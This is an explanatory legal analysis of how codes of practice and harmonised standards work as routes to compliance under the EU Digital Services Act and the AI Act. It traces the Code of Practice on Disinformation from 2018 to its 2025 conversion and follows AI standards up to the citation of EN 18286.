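# Codes of practice and harmonised standards as routes to compliance in EU digital law, from the Digital Services Act to the AI Act

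## From voluntary promises to a code with a law behind it, 2018 to 2022

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 governs online platforms and search engines, and its AI Act of 2024 governs artificial intelligence. Both set duties in general terms and leave much of the detail to codes, which companies can sign, and technical standards, which they can follow. Doing so is voluntary, and the legal benefit varies greatly from one instrument to the next.

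Article 35 of the DSA shows why codes of practice exist. It requires providers of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" against systemic risks such as harm to elections. That wording does not specify which advertisements to refuse, how many fact-checkers to pay or what figures to publish. A statute that did would quickly become outdated. On disinformation, it would also have to regulate speech that is often lawful. *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief on the DSA from the think tank Interface, gives this as one reason for using codes.

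### Self-regulation, co-regulation and four legal effects

The *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003) between the European Parliament, Council and Commission distinguishes self-regulation from co-regulation. In self-regulation, businesses, associations or other private bodies adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". They police these guidelines themselves, and the guidelines have no legal effect. In co-regulation, a law sets the objectives, entrusts recognised parties in the field with reaching them, and specifies what follows if those parties break their agreement or the agreement fails. In today's digital laws, co-regulation means that the law sets the aims and duties, while a code or standard drawn up with private parties supplies the detail under public supervision.

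The 2003 agreement ruled out both methods where "fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". A code on disinformation, which bears directly on freedom of expression, would have been hard to reconcile with that limit. The institutions replaced the agreement in 2016 with one that omits the limit.

A code or standard can have one of four legal effects. From weakest to strongest, they are:

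1. A promise with no legal effect. A platform that promised in 2018 to keep advertising money away from disinformation sites, and then did nothing, broke no law.
2. Participation that counts as a risk-mitigation measure. A very large platform that joins a DSA code can present its participation as one of the measures Article 35 requires, and the Commission can still find those measures inadequate.
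3. A means of demonstrating compliance. The developer of a general-purpose AI model (a model able to do many different tasks) can offer its adherence to an AI Act code as evidence, which the authority weighs case by case.
4. A presumption of conformity. If the maker of a high-risk AI system follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law) that the Official Journal cites, the authority must treat the maker as meeting the duties the standard covers, unless the contrary is shown.

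The AI Act lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", but this is not a presumption of conformity. Some commentaries say that codes carry that presumption, including *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal commentary on the Act's code for general-purpose models, which quotes this provision. Some standards do not bring the presumption either. Interface points out that a provider gets none by adopting a technical standard under the DSA.

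### The 2018 code

The Code of Practice on Disinformation began as a purely voluntary commitment. In April 2018 the Commission called for a self-regulatory code, and in May it convened a forum to produce one. Platforms and advertisers wrote the text, and a "Sounding Board" of media, academic and civil society representatives commented on it. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed on 16 October 2018, together with trade associations for online platforms, advertisers and advertising agencies. Microsoft joined in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020.

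The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* defines disinformation as "verifiably false or misleading information" that is spread for economic gain or to deceive the public and may cause public harm. Its 15 commitments cover five areas: cutting off advertising income, making political advertising transparent, acting against fake accounts and bots, giving users better tools, and opening data to researchers. Six further items deal with reporting, which is why the European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022) counts 21 commitments. To protect speech, the signatories also wrote that governments should not compel them to delete lawful content solely because someone thinks it is false.

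Signatories chose which commitments to accept. Twitter left out two, on helping users judge doubtful news and on giving priority to authoritative sources. Any signatory could leave the code, or drop a single commitment, by giving notice. If the others concluded that a member was unwilling to keep its commitments, they could, after a hearing, "invite such a Signatory to withdraw". The Commission later described expulsion as the code's only sanction, but the text provides only for this invitation. Any leverage over signatories came from the Commission's power to propose a law.

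Before anyone had signed the code, the Sounding Board (2018) found that it had no measurable objectives and no tool for compliance or enforcement, and concluded that it was "by no means self-regulation". The code met the 2003 definition of self-regulation, but the Board used a stricter one that also requires participants to monitor and enforce their own guidelines.

### What the monitors found

National media regulators tested the promises during 2019 through the European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA). ERGA planned for 13 national regulators to check the self-assessment reports from Facebook, Google and Twitter by asking fact-checkers, universities and consumer groups what the companies had done in each country (ERGA, 2020). The plan largely failed because the reports contained almost no national figures. In November 2019 the regulators and the Commission sent the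 companies specific questions for each of the 13 countries, but the answers were again generic. The regulators also asked twice for access to the underlying advertising data and did not get it.

A few regulators looked at advertisements directly. Hungary's regulator examined 816 Facebook ads around the local elections of October 2019. It found that ads in users' news feeds carried no "political ad" label and that some obviously political ads were missing from Facebook's public archive. Poland's regulator followed about 80 political ads over five days before the national election that month. Twitter's archive was out of service for the two weeks before polling day and came back immediately afterwards. In Germany, an expert working for the regulators found that the "Paid for by" notice disappeared from a Facebook ad once a user shared it. These samples are small and mostly concern one company,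 so they show that the transparency tools failed in particular places but not how often they failed across the EU, which only the platforms had the data to measure.

ERGA concluded from the exercise that nobody could verify the companies' reports, the commitments were so general that a signatory could carry them out in part or not at all, and too few services had signed. It recommended moving to co-regulation, with a "formal backstop mechanism" for monitoring and enforcement.

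In September 2020, European Commission staff published their *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, drawing on the companies' self-assessments, the regulators' report, a study by the consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates, and the Commission's report on the 2019 European elections. They credited the code with real changes, including the first public archives of political advertising in the EU. They also listed large enforcement figures. Facebook had acted against more than 600,000 ads in the EU in each of March and April 2019. Google reported 314,288 actions against EU-based advertising accounts for misrepresentation in the year to August 2019, and Twitter had rejected 11,307 ads for unacceptable business practices in the first eight months of 2019.

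Those totals say little about disinformation, as the same staff recognised. Some of the policies behind them dealt with ordinary commercial deception, such as unsupported product claims, and the companies did not separate the two. The staff sorted the code's faults into four groups:

- signatories applied the code unevenly across platforms and countries;
- key terms lacked a shared definition ("issue-based advertising" had none, and only Facebook produced a working one);
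- the commitments left out important problems, including the narrow targeting of political ads at small groups of voters;
- self-regulation had limits of its own, since outsiders escaped the code and nobody independent oversaw those inside.

Throughout, the code had no agreed indicators to show whether it was making any difference. The European Commission wanted two types. Service-level indicators would measure what each company's policies achieved on its own service, and structural indicators would measure how much disinformation people encountered overall.

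The signatories never appointed an outside organisation to review their annual reports, although they had committed to choosing one. Both the regulators and the Commission's staff called this a breach of the code, but it had no legal consequence.

### The 2021 guidance and the strengthened code

By then the Commission had proposed the DSA. In guidance of May 2021, the European Commission (2021) asked the signatories to turn their text into a code of conduct, the proposed law's term for a voluntary code. It singled out advertising income as an area where the code had made too little progress. The platforms' monthly reports on COVID-19 disinformation had also lacked a common template, so nobody could properly compare the companies. The Commission therefore wanted firmer commitments, better indicators and independent checking. It also wanted new members from the whole chain through which money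 reaches disinformation sites, including brands, advertising exchanges and payment services. Joining would stay voluntary, but a signatory that declined a commitment relevant to its service should justify the refusal in public.

The signatories began revising the code in the summer of 2021, and 34 of them signed the new text on 16 June 2022, according to disinfocode.eu's *Discover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*. They now included fact-checkers, civil society groups and advertising technology firms as well as platforms. The 2022 text had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. The version that took effect under the DSA in July 2025 has 43 commitments and again 128 measures, according to disinfocode.eu.

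Much of the new text addresses the complaint that outsiders could not check what the companies reported. Signatories fill in a common reporting template with written answers and figures. The figures, called service-level indicators, cover individual Member States as well as the EU as a whole. Signatories filed their first reports in January 2023. According to the European Commission, very large platforms then reported again after six months and the others once a year. The reports are available on a shared public website, the Transparency Centre. A permanent task force chaired by the Commission reviews the commitments as technology and law change. The signatories also undertook to work towards structural indicators.

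The code remained legally voluntary. Signatories still chose their commitments, and the European Commission said it did not endorse the code, though it considered that the text as a whole met the expectations in its guidance.

### One commitment, 2018 and 2022

The promise on advertising income shows how much the drafting changed. In 2018 the signatories undertook to "disrupt advertising and monetization incentives for relevant behaviours", and their example of such behaviour was a site's misrepresenting itself or its purpose. This did not clearly cover a site that published falsehoods under its own name. The Commission's staff found that platforms had acted against "imposter websites", but that it was unclear whether they had done anything effective about sites that spread disinformation openly. The text also listed steps that policies "may, as appropriate" include, such as working with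 outside verification companies and letting advertisers see where their ads ran. Regulators in Germany and Italy found that the platforms had taken neither step, which was not a breach because the list was optional.

In the 2022 text, signatories that take part in placing ads commit to "defund the dissemination of" disinformation. The commitment now targets the spread of the content, whether or not the site is honest about who runs it. Brookings compared the two versions and noted two further changes. First, "disinformation" now also covers misinformation, which people spread without meaning to deceive, as well as foreign interference and influence operations. Second, under Measure 1.1 the companies themselves must verify where ads appear and keep them away from disinformation, whereas before they only had to give clients the means to check. A company that declines must give reasons, and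 the subscription form that TikTok (2025) used has a column for them, to be completed for each service.

The measure has two indicators. The first is the number of actions a company took to enforce its policies, such as blocking ads on a page or domain, by Member State or language. The second is the estimated value in euros of the advertising income those actions cut off. Both are a clear improvement on Facebook's undifferentiated figure of 600,000 ads a month. Neither measures how much income still gets through, so a rising count could mean better enforcement or more disinformation. Avaaz's *EU Disinformation Code*, a critique by a campaign group that had signed the code, objected that several indicators did not specify what data the platforms had to provide. Four years later EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, was still making the broader complaint that the code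 did not define success or failure and that its figures measured activity instead of impact.

The code could gain legal force only through the DSA. The European Commission's *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) states the aim that, for signatories that run very large platforms, the code should "become a mitigation measure and a Code of Conduct recognised" under that law. The Parliament and the Council had not yet adopted the DSA in June 2022, so a signatory that broke its commitments then faced no greater legal consequences than it would have in 2018.

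## Codes of conduct under the Digital Services Act, 2022 to 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) provides for voluntary codes in binding law. Article 45 governs how a code is drawn up and who assesses it. Most of a code's legal effect comes from other articles, so a company has to read them together to see what it gains by signing.

### How Article 45 works

The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, have a general duty to encourage voluntary EU-wide codes. When a significant systemic risk emerges and concerns several very large platforms or search engines, the Commission may also invite them to help draw up a code, along with smaller services, public authorities and civil society groups. Such a code can include commitments to specific mitigation measures and a framework for regular reporting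 on their results. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, distinguishes codes, which the participants write, from the guidelines on risk mitigation that the Commission can issue in its own name.

The Commission and the Board must "aim to ensure" that a code states its specific objectives, contains key performance indicators to measure progress towards them, and takes account of everyone with an interest, especially citizens. They must also aim to have participants report regularly against those indicators to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where each participant is established. The indicators and reporting duties have to allow for differences in size between participants. These duties fall on the authorities, which are only required to try, so a company does not break the law by signing a code with weak indicators.

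The Commission and the Board then assess whether the code meets these aims, monitor whether it achieves its objectives, and publish their conclusions. Article 45 provides for no formal approval and attaches no legal effect to a favourable assessment. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the Board "may invite" them to take the necessary action. The 2018 code also used the verb "invite" for its strongest response to a failing member.

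Articles 46 and 47 call for two further codes, on online advertising and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The Commission was due to encourage their development by 18 February 2025, but Interface reports that this did not happen. The codes on disinformation and illegal hate speech, which now operate under Article 45, both predate the DSA.

### How a voluntary code gains legal weight

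Article 35 lists measures that a very large platform may take to reduce systemic risks, including cooperation with other platforms through a code of conduct (Article 35(1)(h)). Under recital 104, the Commission may consider adherence to a code an appropriate mitigation measure.

The recital adds that taking part in a code and carrying it out "should not in itself presume compliance", and no article of the DSA creates such a presumption. The Commission can find a platform's measures inadequate even if it accepts that the platform has kept every commitment, for instance because the code does not cover a risk that is serious on that service.

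Under the same recital, if a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part in a code "without proper explanations", the Commission can take the refusal into account when deciding whether the platform has infringed the DSA. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not impose duties, and no article of the DSA makes refusal an infringement.

Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether they have complied with their duties under the DSA and with "any commitments undertaken" under a code of conduct on systemic risks or advertising. The opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor recommends specific steps, and the platform has one month to adopt a report setting out how it will carry them out. If it declines to follow a recommendation, it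 must explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The platform must publish both the audit report and its own report within three months of receiving the audit. The compulsory yearly audit is a substantial change from the 2018 code, whose signatories never appointed the outside reviewer they had promised.

A negative opinion is not itself a penalty. Under Article 73, the Commission can find a platform non-compliant only for breaching the DSA, interim measures, or commitments that the Commission has made binding under Article 71. A company offers these binding commitments during proceedings against it. They are separate from its commitments under a code, which Article 73 does not list. To impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, the Commission has to show that the platform broke a provision such as Article 35.

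When the Commission finds that a very large platform has breached its special duties, Article 75 requires the platform to draw up an action plan to end the infringement. The plan must include an independent audit of its other measures and may include a commitment to participate in a code. The Board has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is sufficient, taking any such commitment into account. If the platform does not carry out the plan properly, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Commission can therefore use penalties to enforce a commitment to join a code, but only against a company that has already infringed the law.

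Griffin concludes from these provisions that participation is "all but inescapable" for very large platforms. Signing is perhaps the simplest way to show risk mitigation, and staying out invites scrutiny. Griffin also sees a legitimacy problem. If codes bind in practice, companies and unelected officials are negotiating rules on contested matters such as online speech outside the legislative process.

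### The conversion of the disinformation code

In July 2024 the Board called for the 2022 disinformation code to become a formal DSA code (Kroet, 2024, *Disinformation code needs formal place under DSA, regulators say*). The signatories asked for an assessment that October and filed the supporting documents in January 2025. On 13 February 2025 the Commission issued an opinion and the Board published separate conclusions. According to *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025), both found that the code met the conditions of Article 45. The code had 42 signatories by then.

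Both bodies also pointed to unfinished work on the rapid response system and the structural indicators. Through the rapid response system, fact-checkers and civil society groups can alert platforms to urgent content that they think threatens an election. The system was running for the European Parliament elections of June 2024, and ERGA (2024), the group of national media regulators, judged that it had worked. The Commission and the Board wanted it to cover every national election and crisis. The structural indicators are meant to measure the code's overall effect. The signatories had published a first set, but when the Commission and the Board endorsed the code, they were still asking for the data needed to develop the indicators, so the code's effect could not yet be properly measured.

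The conversion took effect on 1 July 2025, a date chosen to align audits of the code with the platforms' other DSA audits. The European Commission's press release, *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, called the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for compliance. The word "benchmark" does not appear in Article 45; it indicates how the Commission intends to use the code but adds nothing to the legal effects described above. The press release also said that "full adherence" may count as a mitigation measure, which leaves open what a platform gains by keeping a much shorter list of commitments.

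### Who left and what followed in law

By January 2025, several companies had cut their commitments under the Code of Practice on Disinformation. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares what Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok signed up to in 2022 with the new subscription documents that the Commission published on 22 January 2025. *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025) summarises the results and reports that the number of measures fell by 31%. Microsoft cut the most. Microsoft and Google, including YouTube, dropped every fact-checking measure, while Meta kept its own for the time being. Google, Microsoft and TikTok also withdrew from all the measures on political advertising, saying that they ban such ads.

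The 31% figure is a count of promises, so it doesn't directly measure conduct. It gives a minor reporting measure the same weight as a commitment to use fact-checkers in every country. Some of the fall may be harmless, since a service that really carries no political ads has nothing to label. But Democracy Reporting International and others have documented users getting around the bans, and the code no longer covers the political ads that get through on those services.

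Interface reports that the companies' main argument for opting out was the legal risk of the new audits. It finds this unconvincing, because a platform that abandons measures it helped to design has to show that its substitutes satisfy the DSA. The companies' choice is still understandable, because an auditor can test only the commitments a platform has undertaken, and a cautious company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise less.

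X, then called Twitter, had left the code altogether in May 2023. Věra Jourová, a Vice-President of the Commission, responded that the company's "compliance with EU law will be scrutinised vigorously and urgently". Griffin takes this to confirm that the Commission is open to treating non-compliance with a voluntary code as a breach of Article 35. Jourová's statement is narrower than that reading, since she promised scrutiny under existing law and did not call leaving the code unlawful. In November 2025 Interface found that the Commission had not yet treated non-compliance with a code as a violation of Article 35.

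A platform may lawfully leave the code, because the preamble allows any signatory to withdraw and the DSA preserves the freedom to decide whether to take part. Article 35 requires a platform's measures to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, whether or not it has signed. Democracy Reporting International argues that a platform which opts out must demonstrate that its alternatives are "equally or more effective", and Interface writes that non-signatories must prove they meet equivalent standards, but the DSA contains neither requirement. A platform outside the code does lose a convenient piece of evidence, however, and may face more questions.

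These departures also count against Griffin's conclusion that participation is practically unavoidable, which was published a few months before the January 2025 cuts. One large platform left the code entirely, and others dropped whole chapters shortly before it gained its legal status.

### A platform drops its fact-checking commitment

A very large platform that has committed to working with fact-checkers might end their contracts and instead let users attach corrective notes to one another's posts. Fact-checkers raised this possibility for Meta in Europe after the company abandoned fact-checking in the United States.

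If the platform ends the contracts while it is still signed up to the commitment, the auditor can find a breach and give a negative opinion. The platform then has a month to explain how it will fix the breach or why it will not. If it withdraws from the commitment first, the auditor has nothing to test from that date on.

The audit also covers the platform's duties under the DSA. Article 34 requires a risk assessment before a platform introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. The auditor can ask whether the new notes meet that description and, if so, whether the company assessed them in advance. The auditor can also give a negative opinion on the platform's mitigation measures under Article 35.

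Article 35 does not mention fact-checking, so a platform cannot infringe it merely by ending fact-checking. The Commission would have to establish that disinformation on the service creates a systemic risk, for example to elections, and that the platform's remaining measures are not reasonable, proportionate and effective against it. It must also set out preliminary findings before reaching a decision. The platform's earlier commitment to fact-checking would help the Commission's case, since the platform once accepted the measure as workable and competitors may still apply it. The platform could reply with data showing that users' notes appear quickly and reduce the spread of false posts.

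If the Commission proves its case, it can impose a fine and require an action plan, which might include a return to the code. If it does not, it must close the investigation. The platform could also offer during the proceedings to bring back fact-checking, and the Commission could make that commitment binding under Article 71. The platform could then be fined for breaking it, which was not possible when the commitment was only in the code.

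### What is known about compliance

Most of the evidence since 2022 comes from the platforms' own reports, which are incomplete. In December 2024 ERGA found reporting gaps in areas including support for fact-checking and media literacy, and some very large platforms had not reported for every country in the European Economic Area. The regulators' check of the 2018 code had also failed because national figures were missing. In February 2025 the Commission and the Board asked the signatories to fill the same kind of gap.

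The platforms' first reports under the code's new status appeared in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), and cover July to December 2025. They include chapters on elections and the war in Ukraine. The reports are the companies' own accounts, so they cannot establish whether the companies kept their commitments.

Audits could supply the independent check. Interface found in November 2025 that auditors had not yet tested any code and had no standard method for doing so. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for DSA audits in general. But Stephan Mündges of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network told Jahangir that platforms still have "wiggle room" to set the benchmarks that auditors apply to them. Stanislav Matejka, of the European Platform of Regulatory Authorities, noted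 that the Board wants auditors who understand disinformation and how platforms work.

For example, under the commitment on advertising income, an auditor can check whether a company properly calculated the income it cut off and applied its policy, but not whether the amount is high enough, because the indicator has no target.

### Is the code worth the effort?

EU DisinfoLab argued in July 2026 that the code had put at risk the political capital and civil society resources needed to enforce the DSA. It drew on a Council of Europe guidance note that all EU Member States approved before the DSA's adoption. The note calls for independent audits, sanctions for non-compliance and clear targets. EU DisinfoLab argues that the code lacks a proper way to hold platforms to their commitments, so a company can take part, claim to respect the code and still fail to reduce the risks. Reports of activity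 do not reveal this failure. A report that a company stopped ten harmful incidents, for example, does not show whether it stopped all of them or only ten out of a hundred.

The complaint about sanctions is sound, since Article 73 does not cover code commitments. The complaint about audits is weaker now that Article 37 requires them, although their quality is still in doubt. EU DisinfoLab gives no figure for the effort the code has diverted, so that part of its case rests on its experience in the field. Its director, Alexandre Alaphilippe, had argued in 2025 that the code expects civil society groups to do more monitoring but offers them no money for it.

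The case for codes starts with the vagueness of Articles 34 and 35, which Griffin argues lets platforms decide for themselves which risks matter and make only superficial changes. The alternatives to codes also have drawbacks. If the Commission alone specified what platforms must do about lawful but harmful speech, an executive body would gain considerable influence over expression. Relying on court rulings would take years. A code lets outsiders help define specific measures, and its indicators allow comparison between platforms and over time. Matejka makes a similar argument about disinformation, a risk that the DSA does not define in detail.

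This defence is strongest for the commitments that platforms have kept, because they give an auditor something specific to examine, whereas Article 35 is worded only in general terms. It is much weaker for fact-checking at Google and Microsoft, which withdrew their commitments before the first audit could cover them. The Commission can still use the code as a benchmark in those cases, but it then has to enforce Article 35, which is what EU DisinfoLab wants it to prioritise. EU DisinfoLab noted that, as of July 2026, the code had not been mentioned at the Board's most recent meeting.

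## Harmonised standards under the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The Commission based its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on product-safety law, which relies on technical standards rather than the codes used under the DSA. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act applies this method to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Articles 9 to 15 require these systems to have risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, but they do not set an error rate or prescribe a test.

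### From request to presumption

Under Article 40, a presumption of conformity arises only at the end of a long procedure, which the European Commission outlines in its published answers on AI standards and in its reply to the Ombudsman:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies whose members are national standards institutes. The request lists the legal duties that the standards should cover. The two bodies can refuse it.
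2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, founded in June 2021, drafts the text by consensus. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national institutes. Commission officials attend as observers, but they have no vote and do not draft.
3. In a public enquiry, anyone with an interest can comment on the draft through the national institutes.
4. The national institutes hold a formal vote on the final text.
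5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Companies can now use it, but it does not yet give a presumption.
6. The Commission reviews the standard against the AI Act and its own request.
7. If satisfied, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

The Commission relies on staff of its AI Office and Joint Research Centre for the review. They use a checklist to confirm that requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests are reproducible, and the text does not reinterpret the law. Even after citation, a Member State or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation.

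An annex to each cited standard matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the AI Act, so a provider can see which duties the presumption of conformity covers. The provider must demonstrate compliance with any other duties itself.

Harmonised standards can also determine who assesses a system. Under Article 43, the provider of a high-risk biometric system can carry out the assessment itself if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must use an independent assessor, called a notified body. Some product laws give manufacturers a similar choice. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that manufacturers keep this choice when their product contains high-risk AI.

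### The delay and the fallback

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before Parliament and the Council had adopted the AI Act. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that matched the final law. The new request kept the same ten topics: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards bodies missed its deadline of 31 August 2025, which was ten weeks after the decision.

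The drafts were far from ready. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

The *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures the two bodies adopted in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for final comments. A draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can also skip the formal vote, in which case JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

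Skipping the formal vote saves time, but it weakens the enquiry, which is the main opportunity for people outside JTC 21 to change a text. If someone spots a flaw during the enquiry, the flawed version may still be published. If the Commission then cites it, providers can rely on it until a revised version replaces it.

Under Article 41, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do too little for fundamental rights. It can do so only if no cited standard covers the duty and it expects none within a reasonable period. A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. The Commission's published answers describe the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards",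 which is true compared with codes but leaves out common specifications. Common specifications are also harder to depart from than standards, because a provider that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

The missed deadline met one of the conditions for adopting common specifications under Article 41. In February 2026 the European Commission nevertheless said it had no plans to adopt any. It preferred to support JTC 21, possibly with guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

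The legislature gave providers more time to comply. Recital 2 of the Digital Omnibus cites the "delayed preparation of standards" and the late creation of national authorities and assessment systems as reasons for the heavier-than-expected compliance burden. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

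The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The adopted law sets fixed dates, so if the standards are delayed again, the duties will apply without them and providers will have to prove compliance in other ways. The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission would need to extend or replace it for any standard still unfinished by then.

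### EN 18286, the first standard to arrive

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for keeping their products within the law. The Commission decided that the existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, differed too much from the Act in its concept of risk and its overall purpose. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act, and JTC 21 had to write a new standard, EN 18286.

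The enquiry draft of October 2025, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers the whole life of an AI system. It requires providers to identify the rules that apply to them, assign responsibilities, test the system, control their suppliers, manage later changes, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. Providers can build these steps into an existing quality system, such as one for medical devices.

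According to CEN's record, a vote on formal approval of EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, so the standard seems to have gone through the stage that later drafts may skip. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month.

According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, EN 18286 took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a Spanish engineering news report, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. Older descriptions of the standard as having no legal effect are therefore out of date. CEN's record, which predates publication, labels it "Not Harmonized", and in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC still expected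 the citation later in the year.

Some doubt remains about whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. For these systems, Article 40 as adopted in 2024 refers to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which ends at Article 15, while Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission's 2025 request likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. In practice, however, the Commission treats Article 17 as eligible, since it requested a standard on it, tested ISO/IEC 42001 against it and cited the result. Recital 21 of the Digital Omnibus also supports the wider reading, because it refers to standards that give a presumption for the Act's "requirements or obligations". A provider can reasonably rely on this reading, but the Court of Justice would have the final say.

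On the Commission's reading, if a company that sells recruitment software follows EN 18286 in full when the rules apply in December 2027, a national authority that doubts its quality management will have to show what is wrong with it. The standard gives the company no presumption of conformity on whether the training data was representative or whether recruiters can override the software's rankings, because those questions fall under Articles 10 and 14. A competitor can also comply with a quality system of its own design, but it has to persuade the authority that the system meets the requirements. Smaller companies may not need the full standard, since the Digital Omnibus extends a simplified form of the quality management duty from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized enterprises.

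### The missing standards

Quality management, the subject of EN 18286, is one of the ten topics in the Commission's request. EN 18286 was the first standard cited under the AI Act, so in mid-October 2026 a provider could not yet obtain a presumption of conformity for the other nine. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a working draft in October 2025, the stage before public enquiry, and CEN's 2026 record still listed it as under development. The delay also affects EN 18286, whose enquiry draft refers readers to prEN 18228 for more information on fundamental rights.

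Providers can also use the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, to show that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. If the system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

The Digital Omnibus calls on the Commission to request further standardisation documents that combine the AI Act's duties with those of product laws, so that a medical device maker, for instance, can avoid duplicate tests and paperwork. These documents are meant to build on cited AI standards, most of which do not exist yet.

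Article 40 also allows for standards on general-purpose AI models, but the Commission did not request any in 2023 or 2025. All ten topics in its requests concern high-risk systems, and the Commission confirms that the standards now in preparation do too. The further request envisaged in the Digital Omnibus is also for high-risk systems. The developer of a general-purpose model therefore has no standard that would give it a presumption of conformity, and can turn only to a code of practice.

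### Who decides on fundamental rights?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards and that the public has a right to know whom the experts work for. The recruitment example illustrates its concern about fundamental rights. A standard on accuracy might determine how much worse the software may perform for one ethnic group than for another. Setting that limit is partly a technical matter and partly a decision about discrimination. A provider that stays within the limit would be presumed to meet the Act's accuracy requirement.

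The complaint relied on two rulings of the Court of Justice. *James Elliott* (2016) arose from an Irish dispute over defective building material. The Court held that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law and stressed that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text before citing it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

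The European Commission accepts both rulings but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. Until then, it says, the public has no equivalent right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. By this reasoning, the Commission must now disclose EN 18286 on request, even though the standards bodies charge for copies. The rulings do not settle access to documents from the earlier stages. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

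On industry dominance, the Commission cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. It found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence of balance because the Commission gives no response rate, holds no official statistics and can see only which national institute nominated each expert. Independent experts may also have industry clients, which is why the complaint asked for consultants to disclose theirs. A headcount also would not show who does most of the drafting.

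There is better evidence that other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. All three receive EU funding. The Commission rejects the complainant's proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the committee, arguing that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

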